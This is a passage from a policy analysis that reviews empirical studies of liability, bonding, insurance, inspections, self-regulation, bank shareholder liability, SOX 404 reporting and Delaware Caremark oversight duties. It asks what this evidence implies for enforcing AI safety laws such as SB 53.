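Some workplace chemicals cause cancer decades after a worker breathes them in. A company that expects to be sued over such cancers can hand the dangerous task to a small, separate firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for signs of this by studying small firms that entered the U.S. economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts became more willing to make employers pay for such diseases. They linked the change in liability to a substantial increase in small firms in risky industries.

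The timing fits the theory, but small firms may have entered those industries for other reasons, such as new technology. Ringleb and Wiggins also counted firms rather than accidents, so their results don't show that the newcomers were more careless than the companies they replaced.

Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared unintended releases of toxic chemicals across American states and over time to estimate the effect of making polluters strictly liable. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, but the effect varied with the size of the firm. According to Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, the exception was the smallest firms, for which the model predicts that liability will fail.

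Alberini and Austin found this benefit of strict liability only when they modelled the states' choice of rule together with the spills. The adjustment matters because states with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison can make the rule look ineffective even if it works. They also found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown under strict liability, although small firms may have specialised in riskier production. The finding on the number of firms fits poorly with Ringleb and Wiggins's account, in which liability encourages companies to split up.

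Boomhower objects that both studies rely on comparing different states, industries or sizes of firm. Small firms may have more accidents because they are less experienced, for example, rather than because they expect to avoid paying for the damage. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a change in what firms would have to pay that is unrelated to their skill.

### Parent companies and toxic waste

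The U.S. Supreme Court made such a change in 1998. The federal Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanup, at an average cost of $43 million per site. Often the owner is a subsidiary that cannot afford the bill, and the government then tries to collect from its parent company. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some of them if it merely had the power to. The other four usually protected the parent unless it had abused the legal separation between the two companies.

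In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent company was liable as an operator only if it had helped run the polluting site itself. Parents in seven circuits then had less to lose if a subsidiary failed, while little changed for parents in the other four.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling to test whether parents' liability had been making subsidiaries more careful. They used Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on plants' toxic chemical releases between 1994 and 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Many parents owned plants in both groups of circuits, so Akey and Appel could compare plants with the same owner that had been subject to different rules.

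Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the other plants. Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups rarely address, did not clearly change. Ground pollution also did not clearly change at plants in the same circuits that had no parent company, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation.

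The increase seems to reflect less care rather than more production. Output and employment hardly changed, but the affected plants became 15 to 17 percent less likely to adjust their production processes to reduce pollution. The extra waste also came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, a sign of financial weakness. The model predicts the largest effect among such subsidiaries, because a parent company has to worry about a subsidiary's clean-up costs only if the subsidiary can't pay them.

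Investors apparently valued the protection. Around the Court's hearing, shares in the parent companies with the most plants in the affected circuits gained about 1 percent relative to other parents' shares, after adjusting for market movements. They made no further gain when the Court announced its decision, perhaps because investors had already guessed the outcome.

The figure of 5 to 9 percent is less certain than the direction of the change. Plants report their own emissions, although an EPA audit found that most industries' figures were within 3 percent of its surveyors' estimates. Nearly 85 percent of the reports showed no ground pollution. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel included these reports by adding one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method produces estimates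 that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign.

Two of Akey and Appel's other results avoid this problem. The affected plants released a larger share of their total emissions into the ground, and the fall in process improvements does not involve the logarithm. Although the study covers thousands of plants, the legal rule varied among only eleven circuits, which makes a coincidence harder to rule out. The result still holds when any one circuit is removed.

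The ruling is also a test of whether regulation before harm can make up for weak liability. Another federal law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, already governed how working plants handled and disposed of waste. Pollution still rose, including from chemicals known to harm people. Akey and Appel suggest that neither law fully substitutes for the other, partly because regulators do not know everything a plant does.

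Parent companies may also choose their corporate structure to limit their liability. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research that found an association between each additional layer of companies separating parent from plant and 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is weaker evidence than the effect of a court ruling, because companies with more polluting businesses may have other reasons for complicated structures.

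### Making oil producers pay in advance

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that nothing leaks into the groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing. If the owner goes out of business before plugging the well, it becomes an "orphan well", which the state has to plug. In 2001 Texas had 5,302 oil and gas producers, most with annual revenues below $1 million. In 2001 and 2002, the state imposed $5.2 million in penalties for violations of its oil and gas rules but collected only $1.7 million, usually because the offender had closed and had no assets.

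The state could fine the owner of an unplugged well as soon as an inspector found it, without waiting for an accident. But a company with no money could ignore the fine as easily as a claim for damages, so even a small penalty imposed before harm works only if the firm can pay it.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to have a bond. Previously, most producers had avoided this by paying the state $100 a year. Under the new law, most chose a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer fails and leaves environmental costs behind. A producer with up to ten wells could cover them all with a $25,000 bond. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of the bond's value each year, but could charge more than 10 or 15 percent if a producer was financially weak or had a poor safety record. A $25,000 bond cost $500 a year at 2 percent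 and $3,750 at 15 percent.

The law thus made weak and careless producers start paying for their risks before any accident. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how they responded. From March 2002, producers needed a bond to renew their annual licence. The state had assigned each firm's renewal month based on the date of its first application, and the firm could not change it. One producer might therefore need a bond in March, while a very similar one that had renewed in February could wait almost a year.

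Many small producers left the industry when the requirement began to apply to them. The requirement raised the share of firms leaving by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10 percent, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28 percent left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7 percent. A comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rules, gives a similar overall effect.

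The firms that left had broken environmental rules 42 percent more often per well than those that stayed, according to Boomhower's 2015 estimates. Small producers that stayed cut their output by about 5 percent. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records. This is probably the best field evidence that being able to avoid liability keeps risky firms in business, because the assigned renewal months make it hard to explain the departures in other ways.

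The environment also seems to have benefited. The table compares the changes with the share of each problem that small producers had caused before the law. Small producers are the smallest firms that together produced a fifth of Texas's oil and gas.

| Problem | Change after the law | Small producers' share before it |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells, per lease operated by firms leaving the industry | Down 65% | Almost 100% |
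| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 23% | 95% of rule violations |
| Blowouts (sudden losses of control over a well), per drilling rig | Down 69%, or 51% after comparison with Louisiana | 40% |

Small producers, which the law affected most, had caused nearly all the orphan wells and rule violations, so the bond plausibly explains both improvements. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but barely changed among large ones. If more lenient inspectors explained the drop, violations should have fallen in both groups.

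The fall in blowouts is harder to attribute to the bond. Even if small producers had stopped having blowouts, the state's total would have fallen by only about 40 percent. Larger producers must have had fewer too, although the law hardly affected them in other ways. A blowout can also cost tens of millions of dollars, while the largest bond most producers would need was $250,000. Boomhower found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the change, but acknowledged that the evidence on pollution and accidents is weaker than that on firms leaving, because it compares Texas before and after the law without using month-by-month differences between firms.

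Bad producers leaving the industry explains only part of the improvement. In Boomhower's 2015 estimates, rule violations per well fell by 19 percent overall and by 16 percent among the firms that stayed. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that many of the remaining firms became more careful. Insurers gave them a reason to, because a bad record could raise the next year's premium.

The bonds changed behaviour even though they didn't cover the full cost of plugging the wells. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, a producer with 1,000 wells of average depth would have needed about $6.6 million to plug them, but could meet the bond requirement for all of them with a single $250,000 bond. *Managing Environmental Liability*, an analysis published by Resources for the Future, found that the required bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states.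 According to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, the money set aside in the 15 states that produce nearly all the country's oil and gas covers less than 2 percent of the projected $151.3 billion clean-up cost.

Where bonds are too small, a well can end up with an owner who can't pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Wells often changed hands as their revenues declined, and the least valuable wells were especially likely to go to firms worth little. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them. A large company can therefore be financially sound the whole time it owns a well and still pass the plugging bill to a firm that will never pay it. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned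 well count continues to grow* quotes a description of wells passing through three or four owners, each with less money than the last.

### Insurance and leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can corrode and leak into water supplies. American rules require tank owners to show that they could pay for a clean-up. Many states set up public funds to cover this cost, but charged owners much the same fee whether their tanks were new or old. An owner with a rusting tank therefore had little financial reason to replace it before it leaked.

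Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied Michigan's switch from its public fund to private insurers, who charged owners more for tanks that were likely to leak. Using 14 years of records from individual facilities, they estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners closed or replaced many of their worst tanks before they failed.

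Because only one state made the switch, something else that happened there at the time could explain part of the fall. Boomhower describes a separate study by Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, who found fewer leaks in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, though they had only statewide totals.

In Michigan, the public fund and insurance both covered clean-up costs and made money available for victims, so comparing them gives better evidence about pricing than about whether owners could pay. Insurance worked because owners paid more for riskier tanks before any leak occurred. Insurers could set prices this way because a tank's age and construction are good guides to its chance of leaking, and they had thousands of earlier leaks to learn from.

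### Inspections before anyone is hurt

Bonds and insurance make a firm pay earlier, but officials can also look for dangers themselves. The clearest test of such inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in high-hazard industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

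The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries afterwards than the others, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26 percent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspected employers lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close. The agency chose which employers to visit at random, so the results can't be explained by inspectors going to places that were already dangerous or already improving.

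The employers already had financial reasons to prevent injuries, including the cost of workers' compensation insurance, so inspections had an effect beyond that of the prospect of paying later. They may have worked by making managers fear a fine or by showing them hazards they had overlooked, and the comparison can't separate the two. The comparison also leaves out any care that employers took because they might be inspected, since employers in the comparison group faced that possibility too. The full effect of an inspection programme could therefore be larger than the 9.4 percent difference.

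Which explanation is right matters a good deal for AI developers. A workplace inspector who has seen hundreds of unguarded saws can tell an employer what to fix. Officials visiting a frontier developer would start with much less experience of what goes wrong, and until they gained it, they might add little beyond the threat of a penalty.

### Promises with and without outside pressure

Some companies promise to police themselves, as large developers do when they publish the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when such promises lead to better behaviour, using American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these facilities had committed to finding and correcting their own violations.

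Facilities were more likely to keep these commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a history of breaking the rules. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

A facility that promises to reform while officials are already pursuing it may mainly want to placate them. Its later failures do not show that it would have behaved better if officials had left it alone, so the finding about threats is not clear evidence against penalties. Neither the promises nor the inspections were random, so some of the differences may reflect which kinds of facilities made promises or attracted inspectors. Even so, the results are discouraging for a law that relies on self-written commitments and has no routine inspections, because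 the companies whose promises most need checking are the ones least likely to keep them.

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation on a large scale after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that members had to adopt, at first without outside certification. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that such a programme is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

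Membership was voluntary, so companies with harder pollution problems may have had more reason to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants. They still found that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the same programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Members may have concentrated on preventing the kind of event that had disgraced the whole industry, and neglected routine pollution that few people noticed. If so, a shared reputation can sometimes make companies more careful without fines or inspectors. But this may hold only after a disaster has shown companies what they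 stand to lose, and AI developers have not had one comparable to Bhopal.

The contrast also gives reason to doubt that minor failings reveal major ones. An official who judged these chemical companies by their routine emissions would have thought that Responsible Care was making them more careless, when their plants were becoming less likely to have accidents. Emissions and accidents may depend on different staff, equipment and budgets. For the same reason, an AI developer's record on minor incidents could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is.

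These three studies cover years before the mid-2000s, when the association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. They therefore test the programme without independent checks, and don't show how much certification improved it.

### How far the findings apply to AI catastrophes

Trout thinks the environmental studies provide strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. The Texas study supports that view for small firms with ordinary accidents, and the *Bestfoods* study extends it to subsidiaries of larger companies. Neither study covered firms that might cause the kind of catastrophe AI laws aim to prevent.

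Researchers can study spills and injuries because there are so many of them, but effects on rarer events are harder to detect. Akey and Appel also tested whether the 1998 ruling made subsidiaries more likely to go out of business, which happened to about 1 plant in 500 each year. Even after extending their data to 2014, they could not tell whether an apparently large increase was real or due to chance.

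With frontier AI, there would be far fewer events to count. Suppose that five developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Together they would cause one every 200 years on average. A law that halved the risk would make that one every 400 years, and nobody could detect the improvement by counting catastrophes. Researchers could count minor incidents or skipped tests instead, but they would have to assume that these rise and fall with the risk of catastrophe. A similar assumption would have failed under Responsible Care, where pollution and accidents did not rise and fall together.

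The harms in these studies were also much smaller, but Shavell's model depends on the size of the harm relative to what the firm could pay. A frontier developer whose model could do $1 trillion of damage is therefore in much the same position as a small Texas producer with a leaking well. Superfund has bankrupted some big companies. The EPA sought $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell and $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco, and recovered only a fraction of each claim after the companies filed for bankruptcy.

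However, the comparison with small producers has limits. Unlike a leading AI developer, a firm with a few declining wells has little future business to protect, but it also gains far less by neglecting precautions.

Finally, most of the harms in these studies had an obvious source. An orphan well stays where its owner drilled it, and the state has a record of who last held the licence. Waste in the ground usually lies beneath or near the plant that produced it. A cyberattack that used an AI model may be much harder to trace. The cancers that interested Ringleb and Wiggins are a closer parallel, since they appeared long after the exposure and often after the employer had gone. But researchers can count only the harms that someone has noticed and recorded. If firms are most careless about dangers that nobody will trace to them, field studies will tend to miss the cases where the threat of later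 punishment works worst.

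## Evidence from banking and corporate oversight

When a bank fails, its depositors and creditors can lose far more than its owners invested, and one failure can set off others. For more than a century, American law made the owners of most banks pay extra after a failure, so economists can test whether a penalty due only after a collapse makes collapses rarer. Companies also have procedural duties much like SB 53's. They must report weaknesses in their accounting controls, and their directors must try to monitor serious risks, but courts and officials often investigate compliance with either duty only after a scandal.

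### Bank shareholders who owed money after a failure

From 1817 until the 1930s, most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 lost the investment and could owe up to $100 more to depositors and other creditors. The banking supervisor collected this money without having to prove that anyone had been careless.

Some states kept ordinary limited liability, which allows a comparison. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001), which covers 1892 to 1930, found that banks took less risk in states with double liability. Fewer banks failed in those states in normal times, but more failed in banking crises, especially in 1930.

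Grossman compared whole states, so a slump that happened to hit the states with double liability hardest could make the rule look useless. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) reduced this problem by comparing about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. They paired states within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis very differently. The paired states also had similar failure rates among nationally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere.

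In the largest banking crisis in American history, distress was 29 percent more common among banks with limited liability than among banks with double liability. Aldunate and colleagues counted a bank as distressed if it closed (even temporarily), sold itself to another bank, or had to issue new shares to replace lost capital.

This is unusually direct evidence that a penalty due only after a disaster can make the disaster less likely. The shareholders' extra money arrived after the bank had failed, so unlike a larger capital reserve, it could not have kept a weak bank open. The expectation of paying must have changed somebody's behaviour. Bank managers and directors, who typically owned many of the shares, may have lent more carefully. Depositors may also have been slower to withdraw their savings, because shareholders would have to help repay them if the bank failed.

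In 1928, banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than the others, so any extra risk must have come from their choice of loans or from gambles they took after their first losses. The balance sheets don't show which. *Reducing Moral Hazard* (2018), a working paper from the U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research, finds that double liability did not reduce bank risk before the Depression, although it did make deposits less prone to runs. It attributes the lack of effect on risk to depositors watching a bank less closely when they can seek payment from its shareholders, which offsets the shareholders' own caution. Third parties harmed by an AI model have no deposits to withdraw, so neither the reduction in runs nor the loss of scrutiny would carry over to them.

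### Bankers with their own property at stake

Before the mid-nineteenth century, much of an American woman's property passed to her husband when they married, and his creditors could take it. States then began passing laws that kept a wife's property separate. In New England, a banker who married after such a law had less to lose from his bank's failure than one who had married before it, even if their wives were equally rich.

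Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to study banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after a law passed borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Bankers who married later were probably also younger, which might explain some of the recklessness, but age alone would not produce that pattern.

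Personal liability therefore seems to have mattered in a general crisis as well as in calm years. Other findings are mixed. Aldunate and colleagues describe a county-level study of 1929 to 1933 that found no significant relation between shareholders' liability and bank closures, and a study of earlier banks that found a benefit in the Panic of 1837 but none in ordinary years. The two studies that compare individual banks most carefully both find that liability helped in a crisis, and they deserve more weight than studies that use state or county totals.

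Double liability was also a modest penalty. In the worked example from the section on firms that cannot pay, a firm with $50 billion in assets spent $115 million a year on care and had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident. Doubling its owners' potential loss to $100 billion would raise that spending to about $150 million and cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, which is still ten times the efficient level.

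Conditions in banking were also favourable for deterrence. It was obvious when a bank had failed and which bank it was, and liability followed without a lawsuit. Bankers in 1928 also knew from experience that banks fail. An AI developer has much less reason to expect liability for a catastrophe that has never happened and that investigators might not trace to its model.

### When the government rescues the firm

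Double liability seems to have worked during the Depression, but legislators repealed it soon after federal deposit insurance, created in 1933, offered another way to protect savers. Shareholders' resentment had also helped turn politicians against the rule. Many shareholders had received demands for payment when they were already short of money, and many had played no part in running the bank.

Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers and leaves its shareholders to bear their own losses. But insured customers have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so it can borrow from them cheaply. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) examines how the New Deal banking laws affected risk-taking, and is one of several studies that found more borrowing among banks whose owners had limited liability. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for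 Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* argues for again making shareholders liable for more than their investment, to offset the risk-taking that public guarantees encourage. Reducing deposit insurance instead can cause bank runs. In 2007, savers at the British bank Northern Rock rushed to withdraw deposits that were only partly insured.

A rescue that keeps the firm in business weakens deterrence more, because it can protect the owners. Suppose the owners of the firm with $50 billion expect a 50% chance that the government would step in after an accident and leave their assets intact. This has the same effect as victims suing only half the time. The firm cuts its spending on care to about $80 million a year, and the yearly chance of an accident doubles to 1 in 500.

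Officials may sincerely promise never to spare a firm from a ruinous penalty and still change their minds after a disaster. The threat of ruin might prevent a disaster, but once one has happened, ruining the firm can't undo it and may hurt many people who did nothing wrong. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all rely on one developer's models, a government may prefer to keep the developer running and reduce its fine. A developer can foresee this and may even have a reason to make itself hard to replace.

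Public anger could make a government less willing to rescue an AI developer. Governments rescue banks mainly to protect depositors and other banks, and a developer whose model had killed thousands of people might get little sympathy. A government could also keep the models running while wiping out the shareholders and dismissing the executives. Owners who expected that would have nearly as much reason to be careful as if no rescue were possible. Officials are also more tempted to forgive large penalties than small ones. When they fine a developer for skipping a test in a year without a disaster, they can choose a sum that hurts the company without threatening its survival, so they have no need to let it off.

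### Reporting weak accounting controls

A company can hide a missing precaution more easily than a bank can hide its own failure. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to expose such weaknesses earlier. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess its internal controls every year. These are the procedures that keep accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also send it. Except at smaller companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls. The company must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts.

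Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested whether companies do this. To be sure that the companies had weak controls, they chose ones that later had to correct their published accounts because of errors arising from such weaknesses. Only 32.4 percent had reported a material weakness in the period when the accounts were wrong. The others had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

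Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditors large fees for other work. They were more likely to report if they were in financial trouble or had a history of accounting problems. A leading AI developer is large and needs a great deal of capital, so these findings suggest it would be less likely to report.

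The 32.4 percent figure probably makes the rule look worse than it is. If an auditor finds a weakness and managers repair it before it damages the accounts, the company never has to correct its accounts and never enters the sample. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that don't lead to a correction. The warnings that companies do give also seem to signal a higher risk of fraud. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, describes a study of about 14,000 opinions by auditors that linked reported weaknesses to frauds revealed within the next three years.

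Still, the silence needs explaining, since the duty was clear and most of these companies had auditors checking that they met it. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, examined what happened afterwards to 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had disclosed a material weakness before the correction. The other 525 had not, though 314 of them admitted to one when they made the correction.

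Companies that had given a warning were more likely to suffer each of four consequences than companies that had stayed silent, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. If the law worked as intended, the silent companies would have fared worse.

| Consequence after correcting the accounts | How much likelier if the company had disclosed a weakness beforehand |
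|---|---|
| Action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| New auditor | 6 to 9% |

Rice and colleagues think the disclosures made it hard for managers to claim later that they had known nothing. They call the evidence on SEC sanctions weaker than the rest. The pattern remained when they looked only at companies with signs of deliberate misstatement, where a penalty for silence would have been easiest to justify.

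The gap may have another explanation. Rice and Weber's earlier study found that troubled companies disclose more often, and these companies probably attract more lawsuits and replace more executives whether or not they disclose. Rice and colleagues controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the market's reaction to the correction, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all of it. Even if the difference explained the whole gap, the study would still offer no sign that companies were penalized for keeping quiet. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning about self-reporting implies that a company should report only if silence is likely to bring a larger penalty, and here silence seems to have brought no larger penalty and possibly a smaller one.

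Section 404 combines a check before harm with penalties that mostly come after it, and its record gives reason to doubt both. Annual audits did not expose most of the weaknesses in Rice and Weber's sample. California's random workplace inspections had better results, but the state sent those inspectors, whereas a company hires and pays its own auditor. Cunningham (2025) told a U.S. House committee that companies had come to design controls more to satisfy auditors than to work well, a form of cosmetic compliance.

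In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt many companies from the auditor's test of their controls. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* puts the number at about 1,596, or roughly 60 percent of those now subject to the test. These companies would still have to assess their own controls and tell investors how well those controls work, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026). They would then be much like AI developers under SB 53, who describe their own precautions without an independent auditor.

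### Directors' duty to watch for serious risks

Fines and damages usually come out of a company's funds, but its directors can sometimes owe money personally. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health care company of that name. The company had paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients, and its shareholders argued that the directors should have been watching. Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings such problems to their attention, but that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight would make them liable.

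In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed this standard and showed how forgiving it was. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court rejected the shareholders' claim against the directors because they had set up a reporting system, even though it had not worked. Directors are liable if they set up no system or consciously ignore the one they have. Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Delaware allows companies to excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

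For the next decade or so, the duty seemed to have almost no force. In 2015, an outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries of listeria, a dangerous food-borne bacterium, killed three people. The company recalled all its ice cream, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. The Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's suit, reasoning that Blue Bell did have food safety systems and that the complaint was really about how well they worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

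Blue Bell's managers had received test reports showing listeria in some plants, but the minutes of board meetings recorded no discussion of them. According to JD Supra, the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food safety from managers and no schedule for discussing it. The company had nominally followed federal monitoring rules, but that did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring anything. Skadden (2019), a law firm, quotes the court's "bottom-line requirement" that a board "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up a reasonable system. The court gave directors great freedom in designing one, but expected them at least to keep informed about risks central to the business, such as contamination at an ice cream maker.

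The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety in 2021. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) recounts that no committee of Boeing's board handled safety, that the directors got no routine reports about it, and that even a deadly crash in 2018 did not prompt them to act. After a warning like that crash, shareholders can more easily show that directors knowingly ignored a danger. Under harm-triggered enforcement, an early accident therefore gives directors a personal reason to prevent the next one. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the court extended the duty to executives, each within their own area of responsibility. At an AI developer, that could include the head of safety.

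### How much the threat is worth

Shareholders rarely win these cases. In *Marchand* and the Boeing case, the courts decided only that the claims could go ahead, which is itself unusual. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* is more encouraging, but it still calls the standard a high bar, though not an insurmountable one. In July 2025, 29 years after the *Caremark* decision, shareholders took an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers to trial, and the parties settled on the second day. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks this was perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to reach trial.

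The damages directors face are also a poor measure of the harm a catastrophe would do. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so damages cover what the company lost, such as fines, recalls and lost sales. If a model did $1 trillion of damage to strangers and the company paid only $50 billion of it, the damages would cover that $50 billion plus the company's lost business. Few directors could personally pay even a small part of that, and many have insurance.

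The duty may still affect boards that never go to trial. Before suing, shareholders with some evidence of wrongdoing can demand certain company records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, but those are the records that mattered at Blue Bell. *Operational AI Washing*, by the law firm Akerman, describes the board's record as the main evidence both for the plaintiff's case and for the company's defense.

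*Marchand* gives directors a different incentive from the one in Viscusi's jury experiments, where a written study of a risk led to heavier punishment. A board with no written record of a central danger looks as if it never tried to monitor it, so directors have a reason to ask about the danger and record the answers. They then have a reason to act, because a recorded warning that they ignored would be the best evidence against them.

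Lawyers do advise boards to respond this way. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) stress that after *Marchand*, directors need adequate records of how they deliberated and what they did about safety and legal compliance. But legal advice is poor evidence that products became safer, because a board can add a safety item to every agenda, listen to a reassuring presentation and record that it did so without making any product safer. Nobody seems to have compared accidents at similar companies that are and aren't subject to the rule, as Akey and Appel did for parent companies' liability. The claim that the duty prevents disasters therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what directors fear.

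### Caremark and AI companies

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on a Caremark claim about oversight of AI risk by mid-May 2026. Much of the legal writing is about companies that use AI rather than build it. For instance, Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* warns that piecemeal supervision by operating staff will not be enough, and that boards need a view of AI risk across the whole company.

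The argument is simpler for a frontier developer. According to The D&O Diary, the duty grows with how critical a risk is to the business, and a company whose only important product is an AI model depends on that model's safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gave it many more shareholders who might bring such a claim.

The duty may not cover dangers that no law addresses. Delaware judges have been most willing to let claims proceed where a company broke the law, and they usually leave ordinary business risks to the directors' judgement. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that the duty might extend to risks outside binding law if the company relies heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread and voluntary standards call for action. It cites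 a 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, but the court dismissed that claim.

SB 53 may put pressure on large developers through shareholder lawsuits as well as fines. A large developer that doesn't follow its own safety framework now breaks a California statute, so its shareholders could argue that the directors ignored a legal duty and not just a business risk. A board that never asked whether staff were running the promised tests would look rather like Blue Bell's. But the shareholders would still need a loss to sue over, and a skipped test that has harmed nobody may not have cost the company anything.

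Boards may also come to depend on AI for warnings. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that public companies increasingly use AI to monitor compliance and detect anomalies. Some also use it to filter internal complaints (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). If such a system filters out a crucial report, the directors can truthfully say they never saw it, which makes it very hard to prove that they knowingly ignored a warning. Shareholders would then have to argue that relying on the system without checking it was itself a failure to try.

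## What happened when AI incidents tested the laws in 2026

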